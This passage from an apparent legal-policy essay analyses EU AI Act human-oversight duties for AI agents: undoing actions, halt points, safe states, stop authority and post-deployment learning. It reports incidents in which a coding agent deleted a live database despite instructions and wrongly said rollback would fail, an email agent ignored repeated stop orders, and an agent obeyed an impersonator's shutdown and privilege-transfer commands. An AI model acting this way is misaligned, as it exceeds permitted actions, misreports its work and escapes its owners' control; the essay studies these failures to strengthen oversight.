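Supporters of the broad reading can cite Article 14(2), which says that human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks. A recruiter who changes "rejected" to "under review" in the database but cannot reach the candidate does little for that person.

The choice of verbs also gives some support to the reading that covers completed actions, because "reverse" would add little to "disregard" and "override" unless it applied to outputs that had already taken effect. Legislators sometimes use near-synonyms together, however, so this argument is not decisive.

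Article 14(4)(d) seems to require providers to supply all three options in "disregard, override *or* reverse", because it leaves the choice among them to the overseer.

The broad reading goes too far if it requires that the overseer can undo every effect. Gardhouse and colleagues seem to read the duty roughly this way when they criticise Article 14(4) for assuming that people can reverse what an agent did. Yet one of AESIA's worked examples of compliance is a smart insulin pump, and nobody can take back insulin once it is in the patient's body. If the duty were this strict, no such pump could go on sale, and neither could any recruitment system that sends candidates its decisions, even though legislators chose to regulate AI in recruitment rather than ban it.

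### Moving the duty forward

A middle reading avoids both problems. Under it, the provider must make reversal possible as far as the action allows and, where an effect would be irreversible, give the overseer a chance to intervene before the action. The overseer can still disregard or override the output, and oversight still serves the aim of preventing harm.

Let *d* be the time the overseer needs to notice a problem and respond, *h* the time the system holds the action before carrying it out, and *w* the time afterwards during which the overseer can still undo it. The overseer can stop or undo the action in time only if *d* ≤ *h* + *w*. For an entry in a database that keeps old values, *w* may be several weeks, so *h* can be zero. For an email, *w* is zero, so *h* must be at least *d*. Gmail's "undo send" button works by delaying each message for up to 30 seconds. That is enough time to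 catch a typing mistake, but not enough if the recruiter overseeing the system is asleep.

Some engineers have proposed much the same arrangement. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether anyone can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation when nobody can. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a pause for human approval before high-risk actions as a direct implementation of Article 14, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer would comply with the article's wording while defeating its purpose.

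The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group have asked for stronger tests, safeguards and human oversight where an AI deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or "difficult-to-reverse". Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, would let lower-risk applications progress faster. The statement is not legally binding, and it concerns deployments rather than single actions. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters may find its deployment hard to reverse even if every email the system has written is still in an outbox. Still, the advisers list difficulty of reversal separately from high risk and high autonomy, which suggests that they consider it a reason for caution in itself.

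The middle reading seems the best of the three, although no court has ruled on the point. The narrow reading leaves the override duty with little practical value for the actions that matter most, and the literal broad reading would ban systems that legislators chose to permit. The middle reading also has weaknesses, since Article 14 does not mention holding actions back and delay can be dangerous. A pump that waited an hour for a doctor's approval could leave a patient without insulin, so for such systems "appropriate and proportionate" has to allow other measures, such as a maximum dose that the doctor sets beforehand.

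### Which actions people can undo

The middle reading works only if the provider knows in advance which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible for the action already has the power to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

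They sort actions into five classes, which apply to the recruitment agent roughly as follows:

| Class | What it means | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Opening a file |
| Restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Recording a score in a database that keeps old values |
| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Booking an interview that the recruiter can cancel |
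| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a record that only a database administrator can restore |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or fully make up for it | Emailing a rejection |

Waghmare and Sufi treat a message to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure. A refund, by contrast, may compensate for a mistaken payment, but it does not help someone who missed their rent in the meantime.

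They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, however, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were in a more serious class. A provider that relied on the draft labels might therefore hold back too few actions.

An action's name may not be enough to classify it as reversible or irreversible. In tests that closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

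### Rollback, compensation and delay

The most direct way to undo an agent's work is to save a copy of the system's state, called a snapshot, and return to it later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can only partly restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores the context and the agent's working environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

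Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a test with 300 tasks in which the software had to undo one change and keep a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because it wiped out both. When Waghmare and Sufi tested text files, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests that included one. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict for a person to resolve when they were on the same line.

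A compensating transaction takes a new action to offset a mistake rather than restoring the old state. Programmers split a long task into steps and give each step a counterpart, such as a refund for a charge. If a later step fails, the software runs the counterparts in reverse order. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent can release the flight for a full refund and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email.

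*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases in which software successfully offsets an effect but an outside consequence of it remains. For example, an employer might correct a rejection the next day and find that the candidate has already accepted another job.

Delaying an action avoids this problem. The Atomix system makes refundable bookings at once but holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for reasons such as a failed or timed-out step. All 500 went out without protection, 400 with compensation alone, and 200 with restarting from a saved checkpoint. Atomix sent none of them, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older methods did equally well but needed more programming for each tool.

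The result depended on email being classified as irreversible. When the researchers gave it the wrong class, Atomix released 300 of the 500.

Staging extends the delay to the whole task. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes its local changes on a separate copy and puts messages to outsiders in an outbox. Software then checks the whole task before anything becomes final. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to colleagues. Cordon caught the problem in time in all 45 risky tasks, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences. It could roll back local changes in about four milliseconds. Chen and colleagues also report that tasks finished about a quarter faster, but that excludes the wait for human approval, which would be the longest part of the recruiter's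 night.

Neither system can check whether a rejection is fair. But Atomix lets a provider add its own check before the final step, so an employer could require the recruiter's approval there.

Undo methods are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing external effects were even rarer.

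### Whether agents repair their own mistakes

Current evidence gives providers little reason to rely on an agent to notice and correct its own errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) had 12 models continue from the moment after each of 129 errors that agents had made. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, repaired the error and finished the task properly in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a repair plan.

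Those rates include errors that may have no remedy. Dokme and colleagues fixed 57 of the errors themselves and proved that 15 could not be fixed, while the other 57 remained uncertain. Even on errors with a known fix, the best model succeeded in only 54% of cases with a plan. Some agents also finished the task but left damage in place, such as a duplicate payment. This happened in 40 of 84 successful runs in one set of tests.

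Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 runs step by step to see when errors could no longer be repaired. They could identify the exact moment for nine errors, and in all nine it was when the mistaken action occurred. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. Only a check before the action, which the middle reading requires, would have helped with errors like the first nine.

Agents that control a computer's screen and mouse do even worse without prompting. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), they returned to an earlier state by themselves in under 1% of cases on average.

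Recovery can also cause new harm. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let an action go through but blocked the confirmation, so the agent could not tell whether it had worked. Two small open models completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from the fault in only 47% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Simply retrying produced duplicates, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. Giving each request a unique reference number prevented duplicate payments where the receiving server checked the number. Without such a check, a recruitment agent might send the same rejection twice, and the recruiter might not know whether a candidate had received one.

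A case from July 2025 shows why the overseer needs an undo control that does not depend on the agent. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's programming agent. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a separation between development and live databases to keep agents' experiments away from real data.

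Recovery worked because a saved copy existed and Lemkin could restore it. If the agent had emailed the executives instead, a rollback would not have recalled the messages.

### An error found after three hours

Suppose the recruitment agent starts at 10 p.m. and sends its rejections immediately. After an alert at 1 a.m., the recruiter discovers that the agent has been marking down applicants with career breaks. By then, it has processed 750 applications, sent 600 rejections and booked 150 interviews.

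Pressing stop protects the 1,250 applicants the agent has not reached. At the same rejection rate, this prevents another 1,000 rejections, some of them unfair, but it does not help the first 750 applicants.

The agent has taken 4,500 actions by then. Half of them, such as opening files and comparing CVs, changed nothing outside the agent. Another 1,500 were database entries recording a score and a status for each applicant. If the database keeps old values, the recruiter can restore them. But returning the whole database to its 10 p.m. state would also erase any applications that arrived during the evening. The recruiter needs to undo only the agent's entries, so the log must identify them.

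The 150 interview bookings require compensating action. The recruiter could cancel some, but this would hurt candidates who did nothing wrong. The employer may prefer to honour them all and add more interviews.

Suppose 81 of the 600 emails went to people with career breaks. Once the recruiter has corrected the instruction, the agent can rescore those 81 applications in about 19 minutes, and perhaps 10 now pass. The recruiter can reverse those 10 decisions and send corrections before most of the candidates wake up. Writing to all 600 at once would be quicker, but it would give the other 590 false hope. The 10 candidates will still have received a mistaken rejection, and anyone who read it at midnight may already have withdrawn or accepted another offer.

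On the narrow reading, the provider has met the override duty, because the recruiter could reverse all 10 decisions. On the literal broad reading, it has not, because the emails and their effects remain. On the middle reading, the database entries are acceptable but the emails are not, because the agent sent them before the recruiter could intervene. If the agent had held the emails until 11 a.m., the recruiter could have deleted the 10 messages from the outbox before any of those candidates received a mistaken rejection.

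## Where an agent can be halted and what a safe halt is

Pressing stop at 1 a.m. only protects the 1,250 applicants still waiting if the whole recruitment agent stops. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, told an agent several times to stop, but it kept going.

Yue was running the OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini and had connected it to her email. In an explanation reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, she said, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, and the agent lost the instruction.

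Screenshots show that Yue ordered the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. It kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only after she killed all the processes on the machine.

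It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the figure at hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. All the accounts trace back to Yue's own posts. She explained the lost instruction, but not why the later messages failed.

An agent that tidies a private inbox is not a high-risk system, so the stop duty would not have applied. The case still matters for the duty because Yue typed the commands into the conversation, where they could work only if the agent read them and acted on them. Killing the processes did not require the agent to do anything.

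### A stop as an institution

Yue knew what was going wrong and had every right to stop it, but she had no means of doing so from her phone. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, treats these as separate requirements. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice and not just a button, and that any rule about stopping has to settle four things:

- Technical means: what anyone can interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects.
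- Authority: who may stop what, and against whose objection.
- Trigger: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- Standing: whose knowledge counts when people decide on a stop or contest one.

An escalator's stop button is about as simple as a stop can be, but even that fails if nobody presses it. On 27 February 2026, a man became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button, although anyone could have. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference.

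Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act deals mainly with technical means. Perez complains that the Act leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. The complaint is slightly too strong about who may order a halt, because Article 26 requires overseers to have "authority", and one who must ask permission before pressing stop arguably lacks it. The complaint is fair about the evidence, since the Act does not indicate whether a recruiter should stop the agent over one strange score or wait for a pattern.

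The Act gives outsiders the least on standing. A rejected job applicant may be the first to suspect a fault. They can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision and complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Perez accepts that someone who contests a single decision usually wants it reviewed, not the system halted. The difficulty comes when many applicants each hold one piece of evidence of the same fault.

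An agent that obeys everyone is also unsafe. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop control should therefore verify who is using it and work outside the agent, so that stopping does not depend on the agent judging or carrying out the command.

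### Six places to halt an agent

When an agent sends an email, the language model only produces a request, and a separate program that has access to the email account carries it out. Perez uses this distinction to identify six places where someone can halt a running agent.

| Place | What a halt achieves | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new instructions | The program may carry out instructions it already has | The model's provider |
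| The connections to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool, such as email | The program may retry or use another tool | The deployer |
| The server running the program | The program stops | Requests already sent; someone can also restart the program elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The program, with its earlier requests still in progress | The model's provider |
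| The processors | The model loses its computing power | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying chips and not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment shuts down | Everything the agent has set going elsewhere; the logs may also be damaged | The utility or data centre |

Halting an agent at any of these places does not recall a sent email or restore a changed record, which is the problem of reversal. The list is also incomplete. For example, OpenAI's test agents communicated through a shared software repository in July 2026, and Perez counts that channel as another place to intervene.

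Suppose the recruitment agent is booking an interview when the recruiter presses stop. It has reserved 10 a.m. on Thursday in the calendar, and the model has just instructed the program to email the invitation. The candidate's status in the database is still "scored".

If the stop reaches only the model, the program still sends the invitation. The model then issues no instruction to update the status, so the candidate has an interview that the database does not show. If someone later restarts the agent from the database, it may book the same person twice.

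Cutting off only the email account makes the invitation fail but leaves Thursday's slot blocked. The model is still running, so it may send the invitation through the calendar instead, or mark the candidate as invited although they have heard nothing. It then goes on to the next application.

If only the program's server stops, the outcome depends on whether the mail system has already accepted the message. If it has, the invitation goes out without a matching record. If not, the candidate hears nothing and the slot stays blocked. Many servers also restart a failed program automatically, so the agent could be running again within a minute.

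The stop duty applies to the AI system, which includes the program and its connections as well as the model, so a button that stops only the model would not satisfy the duty. But the recruiter does not need control of all six places. If one button stops the program, prevents a restart and withdraws its access to the email, calendar and database, the agent can take no further action, whatever the model produces. Perez similarly argues that the program is ordinary software and that ordinary measures, such as revoking a password, will stop it.

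The deeper places in the table matter more when an agent runs across several companies, or when the deployer cannot or will not act. But a halt there can also affect people it isn't aimed at. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Shutting down a model's servers to halt one employer's agent would likewise cut off other customers.

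According to Perez, no AI law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply an agent runs on. In the EU, this gap is smaller for servers. Article 14 does not mention them, but if stopping the server is the only way to interrupt the system, the provider has to give the overseer a way to do that.

### What makes a halt safe

The Act requires that the system come to a halt "in a safe state". The phrase makes most sense for machinery, where engineers distinguish between cutting the power at once and stopping the machine in a controlled way before cutting the power. An escalator can stop either way. Its emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off balance, so operators use a gradual stop for ordinary halts.

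Stopping a chemical plant suddenly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and stopping it abruptly may release them. Perez describes how qualified operators follow written procedures, while automatic systems bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the process towards that state. Engineers have worked out in advance what state the plant should end up in and how to get it there.

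The safe condition also has to last. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down as railway instructions directed, so nothing supplied the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and hours after it was parked, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died. An agent can likewise start acting again after a halt if its server restarts it automatically.

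An agent can do harm by stopping partway through a task, such as after taking a customer's payment but before placing the order. On current train carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. For an agent, the equivalent of a platform is a point between tasks when the calendar, emails and database are consistent. The recruitment agent spends 14.4 seconds on each application, so it is always within 14.4 seconds of such a point.

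But finishing the task is not always safe. If the recruiter presses stop because the rejections are unfair, letting the agent finish would send another unfair rejection. A provider should therefore offer a controlled stop, which tidies up the current task without sending anything to outsiders, and an immediate cut-off in case the controlled stop fails.

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament (2024) adopted amendments to the draft Act that included an exception to the stop duty for interruptions that would increase the risk. That text was dropped during the negotiations, and Article 14(4)(e), which AESIA reproduces in its guide, requires a stop with no such exception.

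Legislators may have dropped the exception because they rejected it, or because they thought the words "in a safe state" already dealt with the problem. Either way, the final text is better on this point. Under the exception, a provider could have left out the stop by arguing that its system was too dangerous to interrupt. The provider must now find a safe way to stop such a system. For an insulin pump, that could mean falling back to a fixed dose that a doctor has set.

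AESIA lists a manual on how to interrupt the system among the documents a provider should write, but does not define a safe state. Perez argues that whether an agent has reached one depends on which of the six places someone stopped and what they preserved at each step, and finds no law that addresses either. Drawing on the examples in *The Law of Stop*, a definition for agents would have to specify at least the following:

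- What happens to a task in progress: whether the agent completes it, cancels it or leaves it for a person.
- Which accounts, queued messages and scheduled jobs the stop shuts off, and in what order.
- Which records survive, in a place the agent cannot alter. A US bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to preserve the model and its operating data. Chinese rules on human-like chat services already require providers to keep records when they stop a service because of a major security threat.
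- How the overseer learns that the stop has worked. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.
- Who keeps essential work going in the meantime.
- Who may restart the system, and on what evidence. After the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, no aircraft could return to service until its operator had completed a specified list of corrections.

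To halt the recruitment agent safely when the recruiter presses stop, the software could first delete the unsent invitation and release Thursday's slot. It would then block the agent's accounts, freeze any waiting emails and turn off automatic restarts. It would save a list of the 750 finished applications, the one in progress and the 1,249 untouched ones, and the recruiter's phone would show that each step had succeeded. Only the head of recruitment would be able to restart the agent, after checking the corrected instruction on a sample of files.

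On that definition, a halt can leave more than a thousand applicants without an answer and still be safe, as long as someone deals with them before the vacancies close. A halt that leaves a candidate with an interview nobody at the company knows about would be unsafe. Article 14 does not include this detail, which would fit naturally in the safe-state clause of the draft European standard on human oversight.

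### Who may stop a running agent

The Act gives powers or duties to stop a system to four parties, and each has a different reason to act.

The recruiter, as overseer, can interrupt the agent at any time under Article 14(4)(e). The employer, as deployer, must suspend use of the agent under Article 26(5) if it has reason to consider that the agent may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. As Perez points out, the employer gets no independent way to discover risks that the instructions don't cover.

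Under Article 20, the provider must act immediately if it has reason to consider that the agent does not comply with the Act. It can correct the agent, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and it must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This is the most effective of the four powers for dealing with a fault in the agent's design, because a provider that can disable the agent remotely can stop it for every employer at once.

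The last party that can intervene is the market surveillance authority. Under Article 79, if it finds that a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, it requires the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the risk within a period the authority may set.

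Fifteen working days is long enough for the recruitment agent, at 2,000 applications a night, to process 30,000 applications on top of those it handled while the authority was investigating. The employer's own duty to suspend should prevent this, but the authority's power matters most when the employer has not acted.

Perez finds that the Act connects these four parties only through notifications. The deployer informs the provider and the authority, and the provider informs its distributors and deployers. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authority within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. The Act sets the order in which the parties learn of a problem, but it doesn't set the order in which they act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

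Public authorities also cannot use the stop that Article 14 requires providers to build. Their closest equivalent is recall, which under Article 3(16) includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. An authority can therefore end an agent's operation, but only through a formal procedure. In recruitment this is mostly tolerable, because the employer can stop the agent within seconds. The gap is more serious if a deployer refuses to act, or if hundreds of employers run the same faulty agent and its provider has gone out of business.

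The duty to act can also move away from the firm able to stop the agent. If an employer puts its own name on the recruitment agent or substantially modifies it, Article 25 can make the employer the provider. The original firm may still run the servers, but for that agent it then owes only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the Act directs this help mainly at assessing compliance, not at stopping the system. An employer can fill part of the gap with a contract that requires the firm to halt the agent on request at any hour.

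Stop requirements in other countries' laws are mostly weaker. Perez surveyed 40 instruments on AI, including laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those apply to systems already in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026. The Korean law allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, the competent agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Authorities in both countries therefore have a power over running systems that EU authorities lack, but neither law sets out how to carry out a stop or when the system may start again.

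The survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it would also exclude the EU's rules on kill functionality for trading firms, which are more detailed than anything in the AI Act. The count of seven therefore understates the amount of law on stopping automated systems, but it fairly reflects how little AI legislation has borrowed from that law.

Perez proposes requiring whoever controls each place in the table to maintain a way to stop the system there. All the parties would agree on an interruption plan before the system goes into use. In an emergency, an authority could order companies such as cloud providers to halt a specified activity. Each order would give reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless renewed. The emergency power would apply only to serious and imminent harm, and unfair rejections would rarely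 meet that standard. The interruption plan is more useful to an ordinary employer, since three or four companies may run different pieces of its agent.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In Perez's incident study, nobody stopped the system in about 80% of cases. He started with the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026 and used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400. For each incident, each model read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez settled disagreements partly by judging cases himself and partly by rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set.

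AI was incidental in 187 of the 1,400 incidents reviewed. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213. In the other 241, the stop most often came from a company's own decision (76 cases), followed by a government order (58), a court order (41) and a cut-off by a platform or cloud company (34). Only 32 were technical stops inside the system, the kind people usually imagine as a kill switch.

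In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology was missing in 126.

The proportions were reversed among the 35 of these cases that involved an autonomous agent, with the technology missing in 30. This supports Article 14's requirement that providers build in a stop, but the overall result suggests that a stop button would have made little difference in most of the recorded cases.

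The 80% figure depends partly on definitions. When a security robot knocked over a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. But Perez resolved most of the remaining doubtful cases in favour of finding a stop, and the figure would have been about 86% if he had done the opposite. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the figure was 83%.

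The split between legal and technical gaps is much less reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The coding rules also classed harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by default, even though they treat reliable screening of such content as technically infeasible. Claude cited this default rule in 331 of the 506 cases classed as legal gaps. Excluding those 331 cases would lower the share of legal gaps from 80% to 58% (175 of 301).

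The result for agents does not depend much on deepfakes, but it is based on few cases and on the coders' judgments of each system's autonomy. Those judgments were among the least reliable in the study. Of the 30 agents for which the technology to stop was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and one was another kind of system. Only six were software agents like OpenClaw or the recruitment agent, and a software agent does not need the hazard sensors that many of the vehicles and robots lacked.

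## Systems that keep learning after deployment

Before anyone restarts a halted agent that has kept learning since deployment, they need to know which version they are restarting. Suppose the provider lets the recruitment agent adjust its scoring every week, based on which candidates the employer later hired. By the tenth week, the version the recruiter stops at 1 a.m. is no longer the one the provider assessed before sale. Restarting it brings back everything it has learned, possibly including the fault.

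The recruiter's knowledge also goes out of date. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term for cases where a user cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. People learn over months when to trust a system, but what they learn applies to the version they used. A recruiter who found out in March that the agent undervalues foreign degrees may still be correcting for that in June, after the agent has started to overvalue them. The recruiter can still override the agent's decisions, but will be checking the wrong files.

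Notifying users of every update would not solve this, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Stopping all updates also has a drawback, because the agent would not adapt as the applicants and jobs change.

### What the Act lets a provider change

Learning after deployment is lawful in itself, since the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) allows for it. Articles 15 and 43 set the duties for systems that learn this way.

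Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these loops occur when a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The recruitment agent receives outcome data only for the candidates it put forward. If it rejects people with career breaks, the employer hires almost none of them, and the new data contain nothing to show that the agent was wrong.

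Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, as the European Commission reproduces it, treats the result as a new AI system that needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) stresses that the old system then no longer exists in law. This settles part of the restart question, because if the agent's learning amounts to a substantial modification, restarting the current version means using a system that nobody has assessed.

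Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider would therefore need to state what the agent learns from, which parts of it can change, and how far its error rates may move.

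The provider still has a lot of control over which changes count as substantial. CERRE imagines a retailer whose screening system retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, whose staff adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, or whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could be routine or substantial, depending on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to draft that assessment broadly. But Recital 128 requires them to have assessed the planned changes as well as listed them, so a provider that claims a wide range of changes should have to show that the system complies across that whole range.

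The technique used to change a system should not affect whether the change counts as a modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might steer a model through its prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it had not modified the system, even if the effect was the same. Article 3(23) gives little support to that argument, because its test is based on a change's effect on compliance and purpose.

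The Act doesn't quantify any of this. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) notes that a conformity claim has no expiry date and no stated level of confidence. It proposes computing a digest, a short code that changes whenever any part of the configuration does, and treating every such change as a substantial modification. That goes well beyond Article 3(23), under which a provider could correct a spelling mistake without a new assessment. The digest is still an easy way to detect changes. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

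US rules on medical devices take a similar approach. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) "predetermined change control plan", which lists expected changes and sets out a protocol for making and checking them, alongside monitoring in real use. Annex IV of the AI Act similarly requires providers to describe planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own.

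Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update covered by a plan makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may perform worse.

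Retraining could also reduce human oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose the recruitment agent holds every application that scores within two points of the cut-off for the recruiter to review, which at first means 100 a night. If retraining spreads the scores out, only 40 might fall within that band.

### Adaptation in a session, retraining and drift

Nannini and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change.

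Within a session, an agent picks tools from a documented list, looks up documents and adjusts to earlier results. After reading ten excellent CVs, for example, it might score the eleventh more harshly. Nannini and colleagues do not consider such adaptation a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Override and stop work as they would for a system that does not learn. Closing the session discards what the agent learned, so a restarted agent behaves as assessed and needs no new assessment.

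Changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after release last longer. The recruiter can still override a bad score, but this corrects one application and leaves the model unchanged. Pressing stop may not be enough either, because retraining often runs as a separate job. If that job trains on the agent's faulty decisions, the agent can get worse while it is halted. The stop therefore has to halt the retraining as well as the agent's actions. Under Article 43(4), the provider needs a new conformity assessment only if the updates go outside the range set in advance and either affect compliance or change the intended purpose.

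Drift is harder to handle, because nobody decides to make the change. An agent may accumulate memories across sessions, use its tools in ways the provider did not expect, or combine those tools to do work outside its documented purpose. The recruitment agent might save a note that a certain manager prefers graduates of two universities, and apply it to every later vacancy. The recruiter can override the resulting scores if they notice them. They can also stop the agent, but reinstalling the assessed model will not help if the agent then reloads its notes.

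It is less clear whether drift calls for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues compare drift with the test in the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under that test, updated software counts as a new product if (1) the update changes its functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, (2) the hazard changes or the risk grows, and (3) someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Drift involves no update or release, a mismatch that Nannini and colleagues call the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

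The AI Act resolves more of that tension than they acknowledge. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the system "continues to be used by the current deployer", so the duty does not depend on a new release. Article 3(23), which defines substantial modification, refers to "a change" and does not require that a person made it on a particular day. An agent's stored notes are part of the system, so a build-up of notes that makes its scores discriminatory can fit the definition, though it is difficult to know when that has happened.

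### Whether agents with untraceable drift can comply

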